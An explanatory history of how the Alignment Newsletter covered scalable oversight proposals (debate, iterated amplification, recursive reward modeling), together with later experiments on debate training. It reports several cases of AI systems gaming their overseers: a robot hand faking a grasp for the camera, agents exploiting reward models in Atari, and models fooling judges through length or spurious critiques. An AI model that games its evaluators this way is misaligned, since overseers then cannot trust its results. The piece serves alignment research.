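# How the Alignment Newsletter covered debate and scalable oversight proposals, 2018 to 2021

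## What was the Alignment Newsletter, and what problem were these proposals meant to solve?

The Alignment Newsletter was an email publication, weekly for most of its run, that summarised new research on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want. Rohin Shah founded it in 2018, while he was a PhD student at Berkeley, and wrote most of its 173 issues, the last of which came out in July 2022. It regularly covered a family of proposals for supervising AI systems whose work people can't judge without help. Researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and the research nonprofit Ought developed these proposals, which they called debate, iterated amplification, recursive reward modeling and factored cognition. In the newsletter's numbering, "AN #34" is the thirty-fourth issue.

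### From internal email to public newsletter

Shah started his doctorate in 2014 in program synthesis, getting computers to write programs from a description of what the programs should do. In his fourth year he became convinced that building safe AI mattered and moved to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a Berkeley research group, according to CHAI's short biography of him, *Rohin Shah*. He finished in 2020 and joined DeepMind. When Robert Wiblin interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast in December 2025, Shah was head of AGI safety and alignment there. In the interview, he named the oversight of superhuman systems as a problem researchers can already iterate on.

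The newsletter began as a way to save colleagues time. According to Shah's *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019), someone at a CHAI seminar suggested that members take turns collecting new papers for one another. Shah already collected and summarised papers for his own notes, so he volunteered to do it all himself, adding a quick summary and advice on who should read what. He tried the format inside CHAI for just under two months, and by the fourth email he found he could not summarise everything he linked to. He sent the first public issue on 9 April 2018 to himself and one test recipient. After he announced the newsletter, the second issue went to 141 subscribers.

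A typical entry gave a work's title and authors, then a summary, then a separate paragraph of opinion. Early issues labeled that paragraph "My opinion"; once other people were writing too, the label named the writer, as in "Rohin's opinion" or "Richard's opinion". The newsletter grouped entries under category headings. One of the first issues had a heading for iterated amplification, and Shah put early commentary on debate under "Scalable oversight". A few items appeared at the top as highlights.

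Every entry also went into a public spreadsheet. Shah thought of the spreadsheet as the real product and described the email as its changelog. He searched it himself a couple of times a week, often to recall what he had thought of a paper. At first, the summaries helped researchers decide whether to read something. Later, Shah wanted some of them to make reading the original unnecessary. In his *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* (2021), he called the two kinds "advertisements" and "explanations", and believed he had moved from the first towards the second. A brief entry from 2018 may therefore reflect the format of the time more than a lack of interest in the work.

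Richard Ngo joined as a second writer in September 2018, and Dan Hendrycks followed soon after to cover robustness and uncertainty. Even so, by the summer of 2019 the newsletter was coming out every two weeks, and Shah (2019) wrote in *Call for contributors to the Alignment Newsletter* that he had a backlog of more than 100 articles. The call brought in new contributors. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) reported that by September the newsletter had eight active summarisers, a formal application process and the option of pay, and that Georg Arndt was taking over as publisher. Sawyer Bernath later helped with publishing. But by April 2021 more than half of the contributors had stopped writing summaries and the rest wrote only occasionally, so Shah was again writing most of the content.

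The newsletter also reached people outside its email list. Shah cross-posted issues to Twitter and to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two web forums where much alignment research first appears. Xiaohu Zhu translated them into Mandarin, and Robert Miles recorded an audio version. The email list had 889 subscribers in April 2019 and 2,443 two years later. Over the same period, the share who opened a typical issue fell from just over 50% to about 39%, but the number of people opening it roughly doubled, from about 450 to 950.

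Shah did not know who most of the subscribers were. He estimated that nearly all the safety and policy researchers in the field would number only 100 or 200. When he looked up 25 random subscribers in 2019, he placed four in the community concerned with existential risk and identified two more as AI researchers sympathetic to it. Another six were researchers with no visible interest in the subject, and he could not easily find five others.

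Each issue took Shah about 15 hours in the first year, or 700 to 800 hours in all. He would have spent roughly half of that time reading and summarising papers anyway, but that share fell as he lost interest in reading so widely. No issue appeared for months after AN #171 in January 2022, although the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* entry still listed over 2,600 subscribers that May. Shah opened AN #172, which Miles read for the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast* in July, by apologising for the gap and admitting that he had been "a bit tired of writing it". He planned to resume, but not on a fixed schedule. One more issue followed that month, AN #173, which is the last in the *Alignment Newsletter* index.

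### How to read the opinions

Shah called the opinions "probably the key feature of the newsletter". He argued that people write papers about ideas they already think are important, and many write partly to impress, so published accounts of an idea lean positive even when the writers are honest. A researcher who did not do the work can tell a less involved reader how much it matters. Shah recognized that his own papers lacked this outside view, and he had no fix for it. Readers seem to have valued the summaries slightly more than the opinions. In a 2021 survey with 66 responses, they rated the regular summaries 4.27 out of 5 on average and the opinions 3.95.

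The opinions were also deliberately mild. From the start, Shah avoided strong criticism of any particular piece of research, and he gave three reasons in the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*. He thought there was about a 90% chance that talking to the authors would improve his view of a work he disliked. He did not want to alienate people. He also worried that, since nearly everyone in the field read the newsletter, it could cause information cascades, in which readers all adopt a belief because it appeared there and then grow more confident when they see that everyone else holds it too.

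On balance, Shah was not very worried about the cascade risk. He thought the newsletter covered too many ideas for any single one to be likely to spread, so only "big" ideas that he repeated often could do harm. His example was his opposition to the picture of AI risk associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. That picture was still common among researchers after a year of the newsletter. One commenter agreed and added that clearly separating a paper's claims from Shah's opinions discouraged uncritical agreement.

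Shah acknowledged that by not saying everything he believed, he risked giving wrong impressions. He put his strong critiques in a private version that circulated inside CHAI and removed them from the public one, so a lukewarm public opinion of, say, recursive reward modeling is weak evidence of how he privately rated it. A reader who commented on the retrospective thought this restraint was sensible for a newsletter, but said that the lack of strong negative opinions also made it less urgent to write in with corrections. Shah received a comment on the content perhaps once every three or four weeks, and he attributed his short list of known mistakes mainly to the lack of feedback.

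His own views on alignment also shifted. In the 2021 retrospective he wrote that they had seemed to change "wildly every couple of months" until they settled shortly after the newsletter's first anniversary. He doubted that in August 2019 he would have endorsed what he might have said in August 2018. The first opinions on debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling all date from 2018, so they can fairly be read as early reactions, written while his views were still changing.

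The later opinions have the opposite weakness. By August 2019 Shah thought he had developed "idiosyncratic beliefs" and become worse at seeing a post from its author's perspective. This was one reason he wanted more writers. By 2021 he was choosing articles partly by how well they fit his understanding of alignment, and he told readers not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of people's work.

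About a month after the 2021 survey, Shah described his editorial practice in AN #149, without promising to keep to it. He covered work that offered something conceptually new, with decent evidence that it was true or useful. He would usually skip a replication unless he had doubted the original result. He highlighted an article if he thought most technical alignment researchers would benefit from reading it, which is a different test from whether it was good. He often let authors comment on a draft of the entry on their work.

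Shah wrote that his summaries said things the authors would agree with, while his opinions said what he himself believed. But he usually left claims he thought were wrong out of the summary unless they were central to the article, in which case he kept them and typically noted his disagreement in the opinion. A summary can therefore be accurate in every sentence and still make a paper seem more convincing than it is, and anyone who relies on the summaries today can detect this only by comparing them with the originals.

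### The problem: judging work one cannot judge

All of the proposals start from the limits of training from human feedback. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used this method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The robot begins by moving at random. Every so often, a person watches two short clips of its behaviour and picks the one that looks more like a backflip. The system uses these choices to build a reward model, a function that scores behaviour in the way that best explains the person's preferences. The robot then learns by trial and error to get higher scores, while the person compares more pairs of clips, which the system selects where the reward model is least certain.

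About 900 such choices were enough to teach the robot to flip. They took one person less than an hour, while the robot needed about 70 hours of simulated practice. The researchers also spent two hours writing a scoring formula by hand, but it produced a less elegant flip.

A backflip suits the method because it is hard to specify but easy to recognise. Recognition failed with another robot in the same project, which was meant to grasp an object. It learned instead to place its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the people judging the clips into thinking it was grasping the object. Once the researchers noticed the trick, they solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. The reward model could not have revealed the trick, because it had learned from the judges' mistaken approvals.

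OpenAI's post *AI safety via debate* (2018) gives the example of a person who asks an AI system for the best place to go on vacation and is told Alaska. The person can tell whether Alaska sounds appealing, but whether it is the best choice depends on every destination the system did not mention, and on practical details such as whether a passport would arrive in time for a trip abroad. Someone who rates the answer without researching these is mostly rating how good it sounds. Enough training on such ratings will favour persuasive recommendations over well-researched ones, much as it favoured the hand in front of the camera, and this time there may be no equivalent of the white lines to add. The stakes are higher in OpenAI's other examples, an agent working in computer security and one coordinating a large set of industrial robots. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018),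 the paper behind the post, makes the general point that asking people to judge behaviour can fail when the task is too complicated for them to judge directly.

This area is usually called scalable oversight, a term that first had a narrower meaning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) used it for cases where the designer has a way to evaluate the objective but finds it too expensive to do so often. For instance, a cleaning robot has to meet requirements that its owner could check but will not check every time. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, lists both this problem and a second one, that some behaviour is too complex for people to evaluate well, such as summaries of whole books or complicated computer code. More money and more raters ease the first problem but do little for the second, because a thousand people who cannot follow a piece of code can evaluate it little better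 than one such person can. The proposals Shah covered were mainly meant to solve the second problem.

These proposals all give the human judge help, usually from AI systems, and reduce a hard judgement to ones a person can make. In debate, two AI systems argue for rival answers and a judge picks the winner. The hope is that a false claim is easier to spot when a capable opponent points out the flaw. Iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano developed, repeatedly trains a model to match what a person can achieve with help from copies of the current model, so that the person and the model improve together. Recursive reward modeling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed at DeepMind, uses AI systems trained with reward models on easier tasks to help people evaluate the next, harder task. Factored cognition, which Ought studied in experiments with human participants, is an attempt to solve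 a hard task by splitting it into small pieces, each done by someone who sees little of the whole.

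## How did the newsletter explain debate in 2018, and how has debate fared in tests with AI models?

The newsletter first covered debate in AN #5, on 7 May 2018, four days after OpenAI published the idea, and later coverage refers readers back to that issue. A week later, in AN #6, Shah admitted that he had at first found a central claim of the proposal unintuitive, namely that one short exchange can stand in for an argument far too large for anyone to read.

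### The rules of the game

In Irving and colleagues' proposal, two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A person reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, meaning one agent gains only what the other loses, and each agent learns to raise its own chance of winning. Both can be copies of one model playing against itself, which is how AlphaZero learned Go.

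The agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so the rules don't force either agent to defend a falsehood. Debates are needed only during training, and afterwards the system can answer questions directly. Irving and colleagues expected a reward model trained on human verdicts to judge most of the debates, because human time is expensive.

The proposal depends on the claim that in this game it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, an agent that opens with a false answer will probably lose, and training pushes both agents towards true answers and the best support for them. Otherwise, the same training produces skilled liars. Irving and colleagues offered some evidence for the claim but said that whether it holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

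### Why one line of argument might be enough

In the vacation example, suppose one agent, Alice, answers Alaska and the other, Bob, answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one agent no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns.

Neither debater has mentioned Bali's beaches, the Alaskan summer or any of the other destinations. A complete comparison would cover every objection to each claim and every reply to each objection. These arguments form a tree, and the debate follows a single path through it.

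The path is informative because each agent wants to win and so makes the strongest reply it has at every turn. If Bob still loses, he had no better path to offer. Similarly, the best opening move in Go depends on more continuations than anyone could examine, but a novice can watch two strong players finish one game and count the score.

This requires rules that would seem harsh in a human discussion. An agent that switches arguments loses. If Alice had answered "Bali" with "Wait, no, Hawaii", she would have admitted that Alaska was not the best choice. An agent also wins by refuting just one of its opponent's points, even if the opponent made several, because otherwise the debate would have to cover every branch.

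But the inference depends on how good the players are. If Bob doesn't know about expedited passports, Alaska wins for a bad reason. In a comment on the Alignment Forum's link to the work of Irving and colleagues, Wei Dai asked why Alice would raise the passport if she knew Bob's reply. Irving answered that he was also dissatisfied with the available picture of near-optimal debates.

Wei Dai also argued that short debates favour answers someone can defend briefly. For example, an AI system that has to justify a piece of software in a few sentences may do better to optimise the software's speed than the quality of its design, because speed is easier to demonstrate. Irving accepted that there was a bias, but said one could also describe it as favouring answers people can be confident of. He cared more about whether it would produce misleading answers or only less precise ones.

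A related problem affects answers that rest on many weak pieces of evidence. Alice can state her confidence in each piece honestly and still be too confident about some of them by chance. Bob can then look for the piece she is most overconfident about and attack only that. Christiano was relatively optimistic that some change to the rules could fix this. He was less hopeful about manipulation. He thought limiting debaters to short sentences would help against an AI system able to talk a judge into something dangerous, but would not solve the problem.

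### The analogy with PSPACE and NP

Irving and colleagues stated the argument about paths precisely using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a procedure $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question $q$.

A judge working alone computes $H(q)$ and can solve only problems in the class P, which can be solved quickly. If an agent may propose an answer $x$ for the judge to check, the question becomes whether there is an $x$ that the judge accepts, written $\exists x\, H(q,x)$. This gives the class NP, which contains problems, such as large sudokus, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check. Ordinary training from human feedback corresponds to this level, since the person has to recognise a good answer.

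With an opponent, Alice wins if she has a statement $x$ that survives every possible reply $y$, or $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all" and moves the game up one level of the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP, and most theorists believe it is much larger.

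Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle such a large question. Alice states how many primes there are below some huge number and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob points to that half. They repeat this until only one number is left, which takes about twenty rounds for a range of a million. The judge only has to add and subtract along the way and check whether the last number is prime, and Alice can win only if her original total was correct.

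The theorem assumes perfect play and a judge who always answers the small final question correctly. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. The result supports the narrower conclusion that the judge's limited ability does not by itself have to limit what a system can learn to do truthfully. It doesn't show that training finds the winning strategies or that people resemble $H$. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. Later work with human debaters found a different weakness, obfuscated arguments, in which neither side can find the faulty step, so Bob doesn't know where to point.

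### The test with handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each image, while the debaters saw the whole image. The honest debater argued for the true digit and the malicious debater for a false one. They took turns revealing one pixel each, up to a total of four or six, and the debater whose digit the judge then scored higher won.

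The researchers had trained the judge beforehand on randomly chosen pixels, and its accuracy on those provides the baseline.

| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, malicious claim can change | Debate, claims fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column is the more impressive because the test favored the malicious debater. For every image, the researchers played nine games, one for each false digit, and counted a loss for the honest debater if any of the nine lies worked. Much of the gain came from making the debaters commit to a digit before play began. Without that rule, a malicious debater could adapt its story to the pixels already on the board, and it won whenever the judge guessed wrong. Moving second also helped the honest debater, which won 90.4% of games with six pixels and fixed claims, compared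 with 87.4% when it moved first.

Most of the successful lies claimed that a digit was an 8 or a 9, likely because the debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them. The best proof that a digit isn't an 8 is an empty spot where an 8 would have a line, and the honest debater couldn't show one.

The debaters in this experiment were an untrained search program that simulated 10,000 continuations before each move, with full access to the judge. The experiment therefore tests whether honesty wins when both sides play well, not whether a learning system would discover honest play. The debaters also had only real pixels to show as evidence, whereas a debate in sentences can include false statements.

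### What AN #6 added

OpenAI had also put a debate game for people online. Two players look at a photo of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see, argue about which it is, and may each reveal one pixel. Vaniver, a LessWrong user, tried several games and wrote about them, and Shah (2018) made the write-up the highlight of *The Alignment Newsletter #6*. According to the summary, Vaniver became more optimistic about debate but still worried that its success "relies on the toy examples being toy".

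The game guarantees that the evidence is genuine, unlike most real disputes. If Bob says a green spot is grass and Alice says it is the cat's eye, they can narrow their disagreement until a single pixel settles it. Irving and colleagues warned that debate needs this kind of evidence. For example, arguing about the result of a coin toss isn't useful if no one ever shows the coin.

In the opinion, Shah wrote that how debate picks out a particular path in an argument tree had been "initially quite unintuitive" to him, and that concrete examples like Vaniver's would have helped. He did not say there whether he expected debate to work. The same issue listed a critique by Gordon Worley, *Thoughts on "AI safety via debate"*, with no summary or opinion, so subscribers who did not follow the link saw only the more hopeful of the two reactions.

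### Language models as debaters

By 2024, language models could hold the debates that Irving and colleagues had only imagined. Researchers mostly compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues to a judge for one answer, with no opponent. Consultancy is a rough stand-in for ordinary training from human feedback.

The results depended heavily on what the judge could see. Khan and colleagues used QuALITY, a reading test with long passages, and let the debaters but not the judge read the passage. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and more persuasive debaters helped them further, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. A second 2024 study, led by Zachary Kenton, covered mathematics, coding, logic and problems with images. Its judge was a weaker model that had the same material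 as the debaters on many tasks. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy in this study and did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* described DeepMind's results on closed-book exams, where there is no passage to quote from, as "a little bit disappointing".

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) suggest that some of the earlier gains came from debaters fetching evidence for the judge, not from better checking of arguments. That explanation also applies to the MNIST test, where the debaters saw a picture the judge did not. Irving and colleagues deliberately used this extra knowledge as a substitute for better reasoning, because they had no debaters that could reason better than a judge. The 2024 results suggest that an advantage in knowledge is not interchangeable with an advantage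 in reasoning.

Elasky and colleagues therefore gave the judge all the information. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They scored the judgments with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of models and made no measurable difference in the other two. The gain was 14 points when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro, and nearly 16 when Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6.

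Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge checked less when there was a critic. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

Where debate worked, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong answers. In training, this is more valuable than stopping them from rejecting right ones, because a false approval trains the model to treat a flawed answer as good. The back-and-forth added almost nothing, since one critique did as well as a critique followed by rebuttals. This result fits poorly with the 2018 theory, in which debate becomes more powerful with more turns, although the experiment did not train the debaters to use those turns well.

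### Human judges and AI judges

The original proposal had a person as the judge. Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, before non-expert judges. They ran five experiments with a total of 507 people, and more than 40 experiments with AI judges. The judges chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate with three short turns per side, and chose again.

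With debate, individual human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while with consultancy it stayed near 50%. The experimenters had arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic, which helps explain why they began below chance. This is evidence that debate can correct false beliefs, which Irving and colleagues had been unsure of. But 57.6% is not far above chance, and a training signal that poor would often reward the wrong answer. A weighted vote combining several judges' verdicts did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3% accuracy.

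Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions that the debate had not covered. Accuracy on these questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the reported p-value is 1.0, so the test gives no reason to think the change was more than chance.

Debate helped AI judges less reliably. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Both were already right most of the time, so there were fewer errors for debate to correct.

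Some evidence supports the idea that truth has an advantage in these debates. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue more convincingly for positions they believe. This helps debaters arguing for the truth only to the extent that the models' beliefs are correct.

### Debate in safety plans, and in training

Two organisations included debate in their safety plans in 2025, while the evidence was still mixed. Google DeepMind, where Shah now worked, set out two lines of defence against misaligned AI. The first is to build an aligned model, using robust training and "amplified oversight", its name for scalable oversight. Debate is a leading example of this kind of oversight. The second is meant to limit harm even if the model is misaligned, and includes monitoring and access controls.

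Irving, who had moved to the UK AI Security Institute, co-wrote *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which outlines how developers might one day argue that a system trained through debate is safe. In a post of the same name, the institute announced that it would "dramatically scale up" research on debate and listed the gaps in the argument. The argument relies on debate giving a trustworthy reward and on training reaching the honest strategies that the theory describes.

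A sceptic can object that experiments on current systems cannot show whether lies will still be easier to refute than to tell once debaters far surpass their judges. Supporters answer that debaters need only the goal of winning and enough ability, and that only the judge needs the goal of finding the truth. They concede that trained debaters may behave differently from the ideal players in the theory.

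Most of the tests so far measured how well a judge did after reading a debate, but the purpose of debate is to train better models. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper with Shah as the last author, tried using debate for that purpose. It addressed reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit its judge's mistakes, as the robot hand in front of the camera did.

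The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The trained model played both Alice, who solved a problem, and Bob, who saw the solution and wrote a critique. The judge voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

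Without Bob, the model soon learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. That peak was only slightly higher than without Bob, at 74.7% against 72.6%. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more in practice, because on tasks with no answer key developers can't see when accuracy has peaked and stop there. When the researchers made the judge weaker still, the model learned to fool it sooner. Giving Alice an extra turn to rebut the critique made up for this, whereas a further round wasn't useful in the tests by Elasky and colleagues.

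The result depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, Bob's critiques grew long and he won almost every time because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to hacking the judge unless something restrains the players. A concurrent study by Wells and colleagues, also on mathematics, found that accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

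Limits of up to 150 words kept the game balanced but also prevented Bob from fully explaining a subtle flaw. This resembles the bias that Wei Dai pointed out in 2018, except that here it affects the critic. An objection that takes 400 words to explain can lose to a wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues leave open how to balance the game without restricting what the critic can say.

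## What did the newsletter make of iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling?

Iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling, unlike debate, do not need AI helpers that argue for rival answers. Shah covered both closely in late 2018, when the Alignment Forum was republishing Christiano's older posts on amplification as a sequence and DeepMind released its own research agenda.

### One round of amplification

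Suppose a person can add two numbers but not four, and the current model has learned to add two numbers by copying the person. The person gets the question 1 + 2 + 3 + 4. They ask one copy of the model for 1 + 2 and another for 3 + 4, receive 3 and 7, and add those to get 10. The question and the final answer become a training example. Distillation trains a new model on many such examples until it can answer four-number sums in one step.

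In the next round, the person splits an eight-number sum into two four-number sums, which the new model can already do. The number of terms the model can add doubles each round, so it goes from two to 2,048 after ten rounds, while the person never adds more than two numbers at a time.

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) call the person $H$, the model $X$, and the person working with several copies of the model $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$. The model learns to predict the output of $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$, which gets better whenever $X$ does. At first $X$ answers at random, so it can't help the person and learns only from questions the person can answer alone. If all goes well, the final model approximates what an exponentially large team of copies of the person would do. It needn't work the way the team would, because questions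 are split up only during training.

Iterated amplification is meant for tasks such as comparing two designs for a city's transit system. People judge such designs poorly, and the results take a decade to appear. But a person can ask which design costs more, which is more useful and what could go wrong with each, and can split the question of cost into construction, maintenance and disruption. Combining the answers involves value judgements, such as which risks are acceptable, and Christiano and his co-authors hoped the model would learn these along with the task. AlphaZero improves through a similar loop, with a search program in place of the person, but the rules of Go define what counts as winning, while the only standard in amplification is how the person combines the answers.

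All this assumes that a person coordinating several copies does better than one copy alone. The margin can be small, since the model can still learn from a team that does 10% better. The copies can also work one after another, and they have none of the rivalries of a human team.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five toy problems. One gives the model a table $\sigma$ that sends each of 64 items to another item, and asks where item $x$ ends up after a number of steps. The split is

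$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)).$$

In one problem, one can find where $x$ is after 12 steps by asking where 6 steps lead, then where 6 more lead from there. The other problems included finding the distance between two points in a network and evaluating a variable defined through a chain of other variables.

Amplification was compared with supervised learning, which trains a model on the correct answers. Amplification learned the tasks without those answers, using modestly more training steps and about twice the computation per question. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question and combine the results. It needed so few because a second model learned to imitate the demonstrator and did most of the splitting and combining.

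However, Christiano and colleagues used a hand-written algorithm as the demonstrator instead of a person, and they acknowledged that the experiments did not show whether people can split up interesting real tasks. The algorithm could also look up basic facts, such as a single entry in the table, without error. Even so, each level of splitting lost a little accuracy, because one correct answer depends on several correct answers from the level below. The loss was slight in these tidy problems, but they provide little evidence of how fast errors would build up when the splits are debatable and the facts uncertain. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), described the idea as "in its very early stages".

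### What Shah thought of amplification

Shah summarised the paper in AN #30, and reprinted the summary and his opinion in AN #40 when the sequence reached it. He began by describing an enormous tree of people, in which each person splits a question and passes the pieces on until someone can answer them directly. The training loop has a similar effect but splits each question only once, because the current model answers the pieces.

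The summary reports the results accurately. It says a program did the splitting for speed, but leaves out the paper's admission that the experiments therefore provide no evidence about human splitting. A subscriber could easily have concluded that using people would only have made the experiments slower.

Shah called it his "new favorite post/paper for explaining how iterated amplification works". He added that it left out much of Christiano's thinking and covered only one way to train a system under "a more intelligent and informed overseer".

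AN #33 covered an older post in which Christiano described a powerful system that someone could already program. It would use roughly the AlphaGo method, with a learned model of the world and a reward model trained on human comparisons. The system might learn to make people *think* things were going well, and it might steer into unfamiliar situations where the reward model mistakenly gave high scores. Amplification could help by tying the learned models to a large number of human decisions, although Christiano thought this would also require progress on robustness. Shah liked having this system as a benchmark, because developers have little reason to adopt an aligned system that performs much worse than an unaligned one.

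In AN #34, Shah agreed "quite strongly" with Christiano's case for working out how to align AI built from current techniques. The issue also covered approval-directed agents, which take whatever action their operator would approve of most after long reflection. Shah thought such an agent might need an overseer only slightly smarter than itself, who could correct mistakes as they came up, whereas a fixed goal has to be right in advance. He assumed that the agent had no information hidden from the overseer.

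The operator also has to rate actions carefully. Suppose the agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes the operator knows whether it will hold. If the operator gives full approval to the best action and none to any other, the agent expects driving across to have a 99% chance of full approval, so it drives across.

Christiano proposed getting a smarter overseer through bootstrapping, in which the operator consults the agent while judging it and the two improve together. If the people consulted can also consult others, without end, the result is an idealised process he called HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Shah expected HCH to be easier to analyse mathematically than bootstrapping, but he thought the repeated interaction between the person and a real agent, which HCH lacks, was important for safety.

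Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of aligned AI, were more doubtful. According to the newsletter's summary of a four-hour interview with Christiano in 2018, they objected that existing proposals are "hiding the magic somewhere", and that in amplification the magic is in the amplification step. In the sum above, the magic is knowing that a long sum can be split into two shorter ones. For a task like designing a new drug, there may be no known way to split the work into pieces that are all easier than the whole.

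Shah left the supporting arguments out of that summary and did not reply to this objection there. Christiano partly conceded the point in a LessWrong comment on *New safety research agenda* (Vika, 2018), the post announcing DeepMind's proposal. He valued amplification and distillation as two subproblems that each looked easier than the whole, but expected at least one of them to contain "almost all of the difficulty". On this view, the framework shows where to look for the hard part, but the 2018 experiments, which used ready-made splits, did not examine that part.

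### Recursive reward modeling

A month after the amplification paper, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) set out DeepMind's agenda. The agenda starts from reward modeling, the method that taught the simulated robot to do a backflip. It rests on the assumptions that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour.

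The second assumption has exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer can be as hard as finding it. Leike and colleagues suggested also asking the agent for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to come up with.

Some outcomes are still too hard for a person to evaluate alone. The recursive part of the proposal deals with these:

1. Train an agent $A_1$ with ordinary reward modeling, on a task the user can evaluate unaided.
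2. Use $A_1$ to help the user evaluate a harder task, and train $A_2$ on the resulting feedback.
3. Continue in the same way, with $A_{k-1}$ helping the user evaluate the work of $A_k$.

In one example of recursive reward modeling, an agent writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft in full to rate it would take the user far too long. Other agents could instead summarise the plot, check the spelling, trace how the characters develop and assess the prose. Each of these tasks is narrower than writing a novel, and most educated people could judge the results.

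Together, the assistants must cover everything that matters. If none of them checks whether the plot makes sense, training may change the plot in any way that raises the other scores. Leike and colleagues proposed having one agent list what to check and another look for omissions. They also left open whether small mistakes by $A_{k-1}$ would grow into larger ones in $A_k$. If the errors stay bounded, one can argue step by step, as in a proof by induction, that the last agent is aligned.

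The paper lists five challenges for reward modeling in general. Users may be unable to provide enough feedback. A reward model may be wrong about situations unlike those in its training. Agents may exploit its mistakes. Some outcomes are too harmful to allow even once, so an agent has to learn to avoid them without trying them. Lastly, an agent may fail to learn the behaviour that a correct reward model rewards.

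Agents had already exploited reward models in Atari games. Researchers froze a trained reward model and used it to train a new agent. The agent's score according to the reward model went up while its real game score collapsed. Leike and colleagues called this exploitation "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling", and recommended collecting fresh feedback throughout training so that users can correct loopholes as agents find them. They presented the agenda as a list of research questions, with no guarantee of success.

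### Shah's doubts

The agenda was the first highlight of AN #34. Shah's summary gives the novel example and mentions most of the challenges, but it omits gaps in the evaluation and errors that build up along the chain, the two problems specific to the recursion. He thought the approach "seems less recursive" than debate or amplification. In amplification, the parts of a question are themselves questions, so one model can handle every level, whereas checking a novel's spelling is a different kind of task from writing the novel.

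Leike and colleagues said the same about the tasks, but noted that the agents might share parameters or even be copies of one agent. If Shah is right, each new kind of work may need its own set of assistants, and progress on one kind would help less with the next.

He also pointed out that the method needs outcomes that arrive quickly. An agent that teaches children mathematics takes days or months to produce anything to evaluate, and better evaluators don't shorten the wait. The agenda suggests giving agents a model of the world so they can predict outcomes for the reward model to score. But the reward model would then have to be accurate about events that never happened, which the paper describes as an unsolved problem.

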